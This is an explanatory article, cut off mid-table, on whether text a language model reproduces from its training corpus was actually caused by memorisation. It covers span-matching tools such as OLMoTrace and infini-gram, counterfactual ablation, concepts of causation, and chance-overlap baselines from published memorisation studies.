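# Span matching and counterfactual ablation as evidence that memorised training data causes model outputs

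## What would it mean for memorised text to cause an output?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other documents, and it sometimes writes passages that also occur word for word in that corpus. People who find such a passage often conclude that the source document produced it. Two methods provide evidence about this. Span matching searches a corpus, or a set of retrieved documents, for passages that also occur in a model's output. Counterfactual ablation removes or alters a possible source and measures how the output changes. The two methods can support different conclusions, partly because "the training data caused this output" has several meanings.

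### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, the model predicts each token in a document from the tokens before it. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The finished model doesn't look anything up unless someone connects it to a search engine. Anything it has kept from its training documents is stored in its weights.

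Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. In ordinary use, the software usually picks at random, choosing more probable tokens more often.

A span is an unbroken run of tokens, and an n-gram is a span of exactly n tokens. If every word counts as one token, "leaves at nine" is a 3-gram.

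Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. Researchers usually test it by giving the model the beginning of the passage and checking how it continues. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. The working definitions in *FictionalQA* (2025) separate verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, where the model gives the content of a training text in quite different words, and from stylistic memorisation, where it reproduces only the formatting and turns of phrase.

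### Five routes to the same sentence

Suppose a model writes "The ferry to Tarn Holm leaves the north pier at nine every morning except Sundays." (The island is invented.) A search of the corpus finds the same sentence on the ferry company's web page. The match could have come about in at least five ways.

The model may have learned the sentence from that page and reproduced it, which is what most people have in mind when they see a match. This is surprisingly hard if the sentence occurs only once in the corpus. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted new passages into the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models, and measured how much the models could reproduce after seeing a passage once. The version with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) reproduced at most about 12 tokens, fewer than the ferry sentence has.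 Each training step contained 128 passages, and the larger steps normally used in practice led to less being reproduced. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better. Prashanth and colleagues found that passages with fewer than six duplicates and no simple repeating or counting pattern made up 4.49% of what a 70-million-parameter Pythia model had memorised, and 11.34% for the 12-billion-parameter one.

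The model may have learned the sentence from another copy. Hotels and travel sites copy timetables, so the company's page could be one of two hundred places where the sentence appears. The match doesn't show which copies changed the weights, or whether each changed them a little. The OLMoTrace search tool retrieves at most ten documents for a span and samples them at random when there are more, so a page may appear in the results by chance.

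It is also possible that no single document taught the model the whole sentence. Last year's timetable might have read "at ten every morning except Sundays", making it a near-duplicate (a text that differs from another only in small details), and a hotel page might have supplied the fragment "leaves the north pier at nine". For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted near-copies of a sequence in the training data and scored how strongly the model had memorised the original, from 0.5 (no detectable trace) to 1 (perfectly detectable). Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and ten near-copies with four tokens replaced gave 0.87. Even with about a third of the tokens replaced, the score was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy.

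Some text is easy to guess. Thousands of timetables contain "every morning except Sundays", and if the user's question already mentions Tarn Holm, the north pier and nine o'clock, the model has little left to add. Prashanth and colleagues note that a model can perfectly reproduce a sequence it never saw in training if the sequence follows a pattern it has learned. Huang and colleagues examined by hand the passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model seemed to have memorised although they were rare in its corpus. Of these, 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, 17% followed patterns such as number series, and 8% combined frequent phrases by a rule that was clear from the prompt. The remaining 21% were near-duplicates that differed from other texts in spacing, punctuation or wording. Versions of the model saved before training reached some of these passages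 could already produce them.

Finally, the sentence may have been in the prompt, either because the user pasted in the timetable or because a retrieval-augmented generation system searched for documents and added them to the prompt before the model answered. The corpus would still contain a match, but that match would not have caused the output. Huang and colleagues guarded against this in their memorisation test by discarding every prompt that contained the first eight tokens of the expected continuation.

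### Necessary and sufficient causes

Which of these routes would make the ferry company's page a cause of the sentence depends on what "cause" means. For example, a house burns down after a fire spreads to it from a field. The fire is a necessary cause if the house would not have burned without it, and a sufficient cause if it was enough by itself to burn the house down. Both definitions follow the Legal Theory Lexicon's *Causation* (2004). Because they depend on what would have happened in other circumstances, a record of what did happen rarely shows whether either one is met.

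Suppose two fires start in different fields, join, and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have been enough, so neither was necessary. This is a case of overdetermination, in which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the causes as individually sufficient and only jointly necessary. Under the usual legal test, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened but for the defendant's act. Neither person who set a fire meets this test, but Anglo-American law holds both liable anyway. Philosophers have been less sure. David Lewis, whose theory of causes as difference-makers is the best known of its kind, thought that these cases prompt no clear judgement and so make poor tests of a theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

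Copies in training data are often more complicated than the two fires. If a model needs repetition before it memorises a passage, as Huang and colleagues found, one copy is often not sufficient either. Suppose there are two hundred copies and any fifty would have been enough. No single copy is necessary or sufficient, yet together they produced the memorised text. The law also assigns liability in similar cases, where any two of three factors suffice for the harm. So if researchers remove one document and the output doesn't change, that is weak evidence that the document played no part.

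Suppose two fires are spreading towards a house, and the first burns it down before the second arrives. The first fire caused the destruction, even though the second would have burned the house down anyway. Philosophers call this preemption. Similarly, when a model copies a sentence from its prompt, the prompt may be the cause of the output even if the model could have produced the sentence from memory.

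Lewis extended his theory to events that involve chance by saying that an effect depends on a cause if, without the cause, the effect would have been much less likely than it was. So when software draws each token at random, "the model would not have written this" has to mean "the model would have been much less likely to write this".

### Four claims and the observations they need

Someone who says that the training data caused the ferry sentence could be making any of these claims:

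- The document was in the corpus.
- The model would not have written the sentence without that document.
- The model would not have written it without any copy of the text.
- The model used a stored trace of the text while writing.

A search can settle whether the document was in the corpus, but often the corpus can't be searched. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) had to use a public stand-in for the models' training data, and so could not tell whether the documents it retrieved had been in training. Being "in" the corpus also needs a definition. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) counts a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram with a training document, so the answer depends on n. To check for overlap between test questions and training data, Llama 3's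 developers looked for 8 shared tokens, while GPT-4's looked for 50 shared characters.

Showing that a text was in the training data does not show that it caused an output. OLMoTrace relies on the heuristic that documents which share wording with an output are likely to have influenced it, but warns users against assuming that the retrieved documents had a causal effect. It seems right to treat a match as a reason to suspect a document, but a match does not rule out any of the five routes.

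Testing whether a particular document caused an output requires comparing models trained with it and models trained without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* by training many models on random portions of a corpus. They define counterfactual memorisation as how much better models predict a text when it was in their training data than when it was not. The difference is small for a text with many copies, because models trained without one copy can still learn the text from the others. The measure also averages over many training runs, so it describes the tendency of a training process and does not fully establish what one model did on one occasion.

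To support the claim about all copies, researchers must decide what counts as a copy, delete every copy, and retrain the model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted passages that a model could complete, retrained from scratch, and found that the new model still completed some of them. Where they searched the corpus for an explanation, they found near-duplicates that the filter had missed. If a model still completes a passage after a thorough deletion, that suggests the text is easy to guess.

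Whether a model uses a stored trace depends on what happens inside the network as it writes, so the evidence has to come from there. Huang and colleagues took the internal states a model had computed from the opening of a memorised passage, replaced them with states computed from random text, and checked whether the next token changed. Only some tokens depended on the original states. Ordinary language modelling produced the others, so a single sentence can be partly recalled and partly guessed. Finding a trace also does not identify the document it came from.

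Either of these claims can be true without the other. With two hundred copies of the ferry sentence in the corpus, the model may well use a stored trace of it even though no single page was necessary. Alternatively, the company's page may have been the only source for the departure time, and the model may have learned the fact without the wording, then put it in the most obvious words, which happened to match. In that case the page was necessary, but there was no trace of its phrasing. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between similarity to existing text and causal influence, and adds that documents with a causal influence may look unconnected to the output. The difference also shows up in practice. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares methods that score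 documents by shared wording, by the model's internal states and by estimates of training influence, and finds that their agreement is low overall and varies a good deal with the task.

### Three places to remove a source

To see what a model would write if it had never been trained on a text, researchers can delete the text from the training data and train a new model. This takes a lot of computation, and the emergent misalignment researchers say that the direct test, filtering such documents out of training or adding them, is beyond their computing budget. Removing a passage from the prompt and running the same model again takes much less computation, and shows whether the model, as already trained, needs that passage in its prompt to produce the output. Researchers can also switch off or overwrite parts of the network to learn whether the computation behind the output ran through those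 parts.

Researchers speak of counterfactual effects in all three settings, so it is easy to apply a result from one to another by mistake. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes its analysis of the input as a measure of counterfactual effects, but claims only similarity for its search of the training data, because claiming training influence would require estimating what retraining would do.

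Suppose the ferry sentence is in the prompt and the model has also memorised it. If researchers delete it from the prompt, the model still writes it from memory. If they instead delete every copy from the training data, the retrained model still writes it, copying it from the prompt. Either test alone would suggest that the source it removed did not cause the output. If the sentence disappears only when researchers remove both sources, then either source was enough, and they have to intervene in the network to find out which one the original model was using.

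## How are spans shared with the training data found?

Search tools sort the training corpus beforehand so that they can find the longest spans it shares with a model's answer in seconds. Reading through the corpus for every span in the answer would be impractical, because a 458-token answer contains about 105,000 spans and OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. After finding the matches, the tools discard most of them and pick a few documents to display, which limits what a reader can conclude.

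### Sorting a corpus by its suffixes

Take a corpus of eleven words: "the ferry leaves at nine the last ferry leaves at ten". A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the corpus, so this corpus has eleven suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | at nine the last ferry leaves at ten |
| 2 | 10 | at ten |
| 3 | 2 | ferry leaves at nine the last ferry leaves at ten |
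| 4 | 8 | ferry leaves at ten |
| 5 | 7 | last ferry leaves at ten |
| 6 | 3 | leaves at nine the last ferry leaves at ten |
| 7 | 9 | leaves at ten |
| 8 | 5 | nine the last ferry leaves at ten |
| 9 | 11 | ten |
| 10 | 1 | the ferry leaves at nine the last ferry leaves at ten |
| 11 | 6 | the last ferry leaves at ten |

The middle column (4, 10, 2, 8 and so on) is the suffix array. It doesn't need to contain any text, because a program can go to the fourth or tenth word of the corpus and read on from there.

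Sorting puts suffixes that begin the same way next to each other. To count "ferry leaves at", a program finds the first and last rows that begin with those words. These are rows 3 and 4, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 2 and 8. The program finds the rows by binary search. It looks at the middle row, decides whether the phrase comes before or after it, and repeats this with the remaining half. Doubling the corpus adds only one step, and a corpus of trillions of tokens takes about 40.

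*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine of the same name that uses a suffix array of numbered tokens instead of words. Each token takes up two bytes and its entry in the suffix array takes up another five, so an index of N tokens takes up 7N bytes. The index for OLMo's training data is about 32 terabytes, so it has to stay on disk. The engine's developers indexed four public corpora with about 5 trillion tokens in total. On one of them, the 1.4-trillion-token RedPajama, the engine counts an n-gram's occurrences in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

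### One lookup for each starting position

Suppose a model writes "the last ferry leaves at nine". The toy corpus contains all of these words but not the sentence, since the last ferry there leaves at ten. A binary search for the whole sentence fails to find it, but ends between rows 10 and 11, where the sentence would go if it were in the list. Row 10 shares one word with the start of the sentence ("the") and row 11 shares five, so the longest match that starts at the first word is "the last ferry leaves at".

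The program can ignore the other nine rows because the longest match in the corpus is always one of the two rows next to the sentence's place in the list. The list is sorted, so if a row begins with the same three words as the sentence, every row between it and the sentence's place must begin with those words too. A row farther from that place therefore can't share a longer beginning with the sentence than a nearer row on the same side.

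OLMoTrace, the tool that Liu and colleagues built on infini-gram, uses this to find the longest match at each position with a single lookup. Without it, a program might search for one token, then two, then three, until the count fell to zero, which could take as many lookups as the answer has tokens. OLMoTrace does one lookup starting from each token in the answer, and can run these lookups at the same time because none depends on another.

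In the example, starting at "last" gives "last ferry leaves at", and starting at "ferry" gives "ferry leaves at nine". The remaining positions give shorter pieces of "ferry leaves at nine". The program goes through the spans from left to right and keeps a span only if it ends later than all those before it. This leaves "the last ferry leaves at" and "ferry leaves at nine". These are the maximal matching spans, meaning that neither lies inside a longer match.

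Reading from disk takes most of the time. Liu and colleagues split their index into 12 parts and estimate 960 disk reads for each token in the answer. Their disks can perform up to 80,000 reads a second, so an answer of 100 tokens should take 1.2 seconds. They timed the system on 98 conversations from their institute's internal use of OLMo, with answers averaging 458 tokens. Finding the spans and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

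This part of the method seems very reliable. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) wrote their own version of OLMoTrace, called SimpleTrace, to trace 200,000 model outputs. Liu and colleagues describe the core of OLMoTrace as open source, but Barmina and colleagues found only a wrapper for the search engine and had to rebuild the rest from the published description. They compared the two programs on 19,080 starting positions, and both returned the correct longest match every time. If OLMoTrace finds a maximal span, the span is in the corpus. Inferences from the finished display are less certain, because four more steps follow.

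### Which matches the reader sees

In OLMoTrace, a span can't continue past a full stop or a line break, and it can't begin or end in the middle of a word. If a model reproduces a whole paragraph, the tool may therefore find several sentence-length matches instead of one long match, even though one long match would be stronger evidence of copying. SimpleTrace has a mode without these rules. On 300 model outputs, spans that continued across the end of a sentence accounted for 88% of the tokens that SimpleTrace highlighted and a rebuilt version of OLMoTrace did not.

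In the second step, OLMoTrace keeps only 0.05 × L of the spans, rounded up, where L is the number of tokens in the answer. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23. It chooses them by multiplying together the frequencies in the training data of each span's tokens and taking the spans with the lowest products. Both length and unusual words lower the product. A six-word phrase whose words each make up 1 in 50 words of the corpus has a product of about 6 in 100 billion. A two-word name whose words each occur once in a million has a product of 1 in a trillion, so it ranks ahead of the longer phrase.

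Text without a highlight may therefore also occur word for word in the corpus, because the tool discarded its span at this step, so the highlighted fraction of an answer doesn't measure how much of it matches. A highlighted phrase may also be common, because the product treats each token as independent of the others and doesn't account for words that usually occur together. For example, a paragraph from a software licence gets a tiny product because it contains dozens of tokens, although it may be on millions of pages. A match with such boilerplate is weaker evidence about any one of those pages than a match with a phrase found on only one page is about that page.

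In the third step, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents for each span. Most maximal spans occur no more than ten times, so the tool usually fetches every exact copy. If there are two hundred copies of the ferry timetable, though, it picks ten at random, and the ferry company's own page has only a one in twenty chance of being included. An early version of OLMoTrace left out any span that occurred more than ten times. Its developers changed this because many documents have more than ten copies in the training data, and leaving out their spans made the results incomplete.

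SimpleTrace also stops at ten documents, so it can miss the one a text came from. Barmina and colleagues tested it on 360 pieces of text that they had cut from documents in three corpora, so they knew the source of each piece. SimpleTrace found the exact text every time and the original document 357 times. The other three pieces each occurred in more than ten documents, and SimpleTrace returned other copies, so a reader who took the retrieved documents for the source would have been wrong.

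### Merged spans

In the fourth step, OLMoTrace prepares the results for display. If it fetched the same document for different spans, it lists that document once. It also joins overlapping spans into a single highlight. The two spans from the ferry example overlap at "ferry leaves at", so if the earlier selection kept both in a longer answer, the tool would highlight all of "the last ferry leaves at nine". No document in the toy corpus contains that sentence, and the corpus gives a different time for the last ferry.

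Barmina and colleagues note in an appendix that merging can create a span that never occurs as a whole in the corpus. SimpleTrace joins two spans only after checking that the combined text occurs, and then fetches documents for it. With OLMoTrace, the reader has to open the documents and see where each match ends. This is especially worth doing for long highlights, because people tend to take an unbroken passage as a sign of copying, and a chain of short overlapping matches can look the same. A model that combined common phrases in a new way could produce such a chain without having memorised any one document.

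### Ranking by topic

Finally, OLMoTrace sorts the documents with BM25, a standard search score that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. Each query word adds the following amount to a document's score:

w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is how often the word occurs in the document, w is a weight that is larger when fewer documents contain the word, and k and b are constants. Because f appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the tenth occurrence of a word adds much less than the first. The length term stops long documents from ranking higher just because they contain more words.

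OLMoTrace uses the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query. It uses the documents it has fetched as the collection, so a word counts as rare if few of them contain it. It then sorts the documents into high, medium and low relevance and colours each highlight according to its most relevant document.

A bright highlight indicates that the document is on the same topic as the conversation. If a model writes "every morning except Sundays" in an answer about Tarn Holm, a travel guide to the island that contains the phrase will probably rank above a bus timetable from another country that also contains it, but the model could have learned the phrase from either. The guide may rank first partly because it matches words in the user's question, which the model didn't write. BM25 ignores word order, so the same words in a different order would receive the same score.

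Liu and colleagues tested the ranking by having one human expert rate the relevance of the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). On an early version of the system, the first document scored 1.90 on average and the top five scored 1.43. The researchers then switched to GPT-4o as the judge and used its ratings to adjust the system. Its ratings were slightly lower than the expert's but mostly agreed with them (the rank correlation was 0.73).

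For the final version, GPT-4o gave the first document an average score of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. It rated 63.3% of the first documents and 55.1% of the top five as relevant, meaning a score of 2 or 3. Almost half of the top five therefore contained a word-for-word match with the answer but were about something else or only loosely related. GPT-4o's scores had also guided the choice of settings, so these figures may be slightly too high. During that tuning, choosing spans by probability instead of length raised the relevant share of the top five from 49.4% to 52.9%. Testing whether the documents influenced the model's output would require removing highly ranked ones and checking whether the output changed, which the study did not do.

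### Matching text that has changed

An exact search stops at the first token that differs, so it can miss near-copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* found in experiments that near-copies strengthened a model's memory almost as much as exact copies did.

One remedy is to allow small gaps between exact matches. Barmina and colleagues do this with a measure called near-verbatim recall, adapted from research on extracting whole books from language models. A program finds the runs of words that an output shares with a document, joins runs separated by a small gap, and drops those that are still short. It then repeats both steps with larger limits. The score is the fraction of the output's words in the remaining runs.

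The limits depend on the length of the output. For a 100-word output, the first pass joins runs up to 2 words apart and drops any shorter than 15 words, and the second pass raises these limits to 8 and 35. If the output repeats an 86-word passage from a document but changes the 41st word, an exact search finds one span of 40 words and another of 45. Near-verbatim recall counts them together and gives a score of about 0.85. Scattered phrases of five or ten words add nothing to the score. However, Barmina and colleagues compute the score only for documents that the exact search has fetched, so a near-copy without one of the selected exact spans gets no score.

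*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) builds tolerance for similar words into the search itself. It represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. To search for "olympics gold medal", the program first lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It extends each of these with words similar to "gold", keeps the combinations that occur, and then does the same for "medal". Checking after every word keeps the number of combinations manageable. Each additional query word multiplies the number of lookups by about 2.3, compared with 5.2 when the program skips this check and two related shortcuts.

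The program scores a match from the similarities c between each pair of words, where 1 means identical:

similarity = 1 − log(1 + Σ(β^(1 − c) − 1)), with the logarithm taken to base β = 10,000

The score for two spans is close to their lowest word similarity, with a small deduction for the other differences. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. Added or missing words also lower the score, but words like "the" and "of" lower it only slightly. In tests on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, with queries of at most ten tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

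An exact search for "olympics gold medalist" finds 838 occurrences in that corpus but misses 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist", which differs by one letter. Counting only exact copies would therefore underestimate the number of possible sources by a factor of more than a hundred.

Soft matches are harder to interpret, though, because the similarity score doesn't separate differences in spelling from differences in fact. For the same query, "olympics silver medalist" scores 84.8%, higher than the 82.0% for "olympic gold medallist", which means the same as the query. For the ferry sentence, a soft search could find copies of the company's timetable with altered punctuation, and also timetables for other ferries. The model might have learned the sentence from the altered copies, but it could have learned only the pattern from the other timetables.

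Yoneda and colleagues also tested how much soft search adds to exact matching by looking for benchmark questions (questions used to test models) in the same corpus. They took every run of ten tokens in a question and flagged the question if at least 80% of the runs had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and soft search flagged another 36. They read all 36 and confirmed 29, of which 18 were the same question with small changes such as an added comma, and 11 had the same wording with different numbers. One benchmark question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11, and the corpus has a version with 139 and 19, followed by the solution. The gain is modest here, which suggests that exact matching already finds most copied questions. But soft search compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United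 States", and both searches would miss a thorough paraphrase.

A search can also match passages by meaning alone, without requiring any shared words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* divides the training data of its model, Steerling-8B, into about 11 billion passages and computes a vector for each with a separate model. When Steerling writes something, a small network converts Steerling's internal state into the same kind of vector, and the search returns the passages with the nearest vectors. This can find paraphrases, but it can also return a passage that shares only its subject with the output. The result depends on how the separate model represents meaning as well as on Steerling.

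### What the builders claim

The people who build these tools are mostly careful about causation. The Steerling developers call their search "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". The classical alternative is influence functions, which use gradients to estimate what removing a training example would do, but the developers explain that these are not feasible to compute for a model of this size. Liu and colleagues also give the computation that influence functions require as a reason for using shared wording as a heuristic. They warn against treating the documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it.

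Readers can easily forget that warning because the display looks like a list of references. Unlike a retrieval-augmented generation system, OLMoTrace searches after the model has finished writing, so the model does not receive the listed documents as input. Liu and colleagues suggest using the documents to check facts, but this requires opening a document and judging whether its source is trustworthy.

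Readers could draw stronger conclusions from some of their examples than the warning allows. In one, OLMo writes a story in the style of Tolkien that includes "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool finds the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo says this in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the line is probably quoted on many pages, and there is little reason to single out this one. In another, OLMo solves a competition problem, and the tool finds one step of the calculation, with the result 210, word for word in the data from the last stage of training. The researchers present this as tracing the model's arithmetic to its training data. Since 210 is the correct result, a model that had learned the general method could have written the same line.

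Jiacheng Liu, the lead researcher, told GeekWire, a technology news site, that some documents with false information had gone into training and ended up misleading the model. Finding the same false statement in the corpus can't establish this causal claim. Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior director at the Allen Institute for AI who also worked on the tool, was more guarded: "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

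The weight that intuition deserves depends on how easily the model could have produced the text without having memorised it. GeekWire reports a case where it could have done so very easily. Anthropic had studied how its model Claude adds 36 and 59, and traced the answer to processes inside the network. Researchers at the Allen Institute then found the same sum, with its answer, several times in the training data for their own model, OLMo. The article concludes that Claude may have repeated an answer it had seen, which assumes that Claude's training data is similar to OLMo's. Even a match in Claude's own data would not show whether Claude remembered the answer or calculated it, because either method would give 95.

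## How much overlap is expected from ordinary text?

A whole sentence is harder to match by coincidence than the answer to a sum, but a corpus of trillions of tokens offers many chances for a coincidental match. A match is therefore evidence of recall only if the overlap is greater than similar text would show without memory of the matching document.

### A rough calculation

The surprise that a token carries can be measured in bits. A token with a probability of 1 in 2 carries one bit, a token with a probability of 1 in 8 carries three, and each extra bit halves the probability. If the tokens of a span carry h bits on average, a span of L tokens has a probability of 2^(−hL). A corpus of N tokens has about N places where the span could begin, so the number of chance occurrences to expect is:

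N × 2^(−hL)

OLMo's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens. Assuming three bits per token, each additional token in a span divides the expected number of occurrences by eight. A particular span of 10 tokens should occur about 4,300 times, and one of 14 tokens about once. For a span of 20 tokens, the expected number is four in a million.

This applies to one span picked in advance. A search tool checks every starting position in an answer and keeps the longest match, so an answer of M tokens has about M chances to produce a match. This adds log₂(M)/h tokens to the longest chance match. For an answer of 458 tokens, it adds three tokens, for a total of 17. Across 10,000 answers of 256 tokens each, the longest chance match would be about 21 tokens.

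Doubling the corpus adds only a third of a token to these lengths. The assumed number of bits matters far more:

| Bits per token | Length expected about once in 4.6 trillion tokens | Longest chance match in a 458-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 51 |
| 2 | 21 | 25 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 | 11 | 13 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, made a similar estimate for the Pile, the 334-billion-token corpus used to train the Pythia models. They assumed that nine tokens in ten carry at least 1.8 bits, based on how well the best models had predicted the Pile. If so, almost every span of 23 or more tokens in new text should be absent from the corpus.

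### Where the assumptions fail

Three bits per token is plausible for a reader who already knows the preceding text. But a chance match has no shared context before its first word, and the opening tokens are much harder to guess without context. The formula therefore predicts too many short matches in ordinary prose. Merrill and colleagues found that 98% of the 10-token spans in recent human writing did not occur in the Pile, whereas at three bits per token each span would be expected to occur about 310 times. An expected count of 0.02 would require about 4.4 bits per token.

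Long matches are also more common than the formula predicts, because spans vary around the average. If one 14-token span carries two bits per token and another carries four, the average is still three, but the first should occur about 17,000 times in OLMo's data and the second almost never. The longest match in an answer therefore tends to fall on the answer's most predictable stretch.

The formula fails when people copy text. Software licences, prayers and famous quotations are usually reproduced word for word, so after the opening words the rest adds almost no information. One Pythia output contained a 64-token passage of boilerplate from the Apache software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. At three bits per token, the formula gives an expected count of 5 × 10^−47. The model has almost certainly learned this text. The estimate also fails for mathematical formulas, because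 there may be only one natural way to write them.

### Human writing as a control

Researchers can measure how much human writing overlaps with the same corpus, instead of choosing a value for h. Merrill and colleagues had the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt. They calculated n-gram novelty, the share of n-grams in a text that do not occur in the training corpus.

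Their first control was the Pile's validation set, which was held back from training. However, a quarter of its documents shared a 50-token span with the training data, and 2.4% appeared there in full. Because of this contamination, the researchers switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile's cutoff date.

Pythia's output matched its training corpus, the Pile, more often than this newer writing did at every length above four tokens. About 7% of Pythia's 10-grams occurred in the Pile, compared with 2% of the human writers'. For pairs of tokens, the human writers' share was higher, at 95% compared with 92%. Pythia's longest match was 376 tokens and the human writers' was 66. Because the human text is newer than the Pile, its 66-token match probably comes from a quotation or boilerplate, and it shows that long matches can occur without a language model.

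The same experiments show why higher overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a model has memorised more. Under greedy decoding, 31% of Pythia's 10-grams occurred in the corpus instead of 7%, although its weights were the same. Always picking the most probable token makes text more predictable, which lengthens chance matches. It also lets the model continue a memorised passage that a random choice would have interrupted. Novelty scores can't separate these two effects.

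*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots with people on the same tasks. The training data of most chatbots is secret, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web pages instead. They measured the share of each text that lay inside a matching string of at least 50 characters, discounting wording the model could have taken from the prompt. The average for chatbots ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The median for human-written stories, explanations and film reviews was zero.

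Fifty characters is roughly 12 to 17 tokens, and at about that length the chance calculation no longer settles whether a match is a coincidence. The matches therefore included both common and rare phrases. Anyone might write "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", but "they had to be very careful not to let the German" appears on only a few pages.

The human-written texts also needed checking, because some were copied. Film reviews had a median overlap of zero but an average of more than 7%. The researchers looked up 135 reviews that overlapped by at least 80% and found that 122 were copies of older reviews.

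People are also an imperfect control because they write differently from models. A model that favours familiar phrasing will match more text than a person, even when it isn't reproducing memorised text. When Aerni and colleagues told Llama 3.1 models not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap fell from about 16% to about 6%, so the measure depends on how a model writes as well as on what it has memorised. Their comparison of news articles is more informative because the models and the task stayed the same. Articles about events from before the models' training cutoffs had almost twice as much overlap as articles about later events. However, the comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind, and a model that knows about an event can also repeat its names and quotations.

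### Text the model has not seen

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, applied this idea to word-for-word continuation. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from 2024, after the training data ends. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage exactly.

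For continuations of 10 tokens, the model succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, measured on the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent recall would be expected even on text the model had never seen. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Even 0.04% is too high, because the only success was on a passage that turned out to be in the training data. Since these rates describe whole groups of passages, we can't tell from them which of the 10-token successes were lucky guesses.

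Studies of memorised books often lack a control that uses books from outside the training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study that counted matches of five or more words. The study's researchers did not repeat the same fine-tuning, prompting and matching on such books, so nobody can tell how much of the total was coincidence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does report such controls for 50-token passages. In one of them, the only signal came from four small areas that did not appear to be false positives.

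### One model, five kinds of prompt

Barmina and colleagues also count a match as long if it has at least 50 tokens. Their framework, PropMe, compares how much training text a model reproduces when nobody is trying to extract it with how much it reproduces under a deliberate attack. They tested three open models whose full training corpora they could search:

- Comma, with 7 billion parameters, learned from Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text.
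- DFM Decoder is a version of Comma with further training, two-thirds of it on Dynaword, a Danish corpus, and the rest on Common Pile.
- OLMo 3 32B learned from Dolma 3, which has about 6 trillion tokens.

The models generated text under five conditions: with no prompt, after one common word such as "The", after an everyday sentence, after a sentence from an unseen source that resembles the training data, and after the first 50 tokens of a training document (the attack). For each condition, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens per pairing of model and corpus, or 200,000 in total.

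The researchers first removed every prompt sentence that appeared in full in the corpus. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences that volunteers wrote for the website Tatoeba, 358 appeared in Common Pile and 826 in the much larger Dolma 3. Some of these matches may be copies from Tatoeba itself, but sentences of around 11 tokens clearly often match text in a corpus.

The table gives the average length in tokens of each output's longest match, followed by the share of outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens.

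| Model and corpus | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 36 (17.7%) | 29 (10.9%) | 14 (0.9%) | 16 (2.1%) | 32 (13.6%) |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 10 (1.9%) | 19 (6.5%) | 13 (0.6%) | 15 (1.4%) | 30 (11.4%) |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 26 (11.0%) | 20 (3.3%) | 16 (0.4%) | 17 (2.8%) | 25 (10.1%) |
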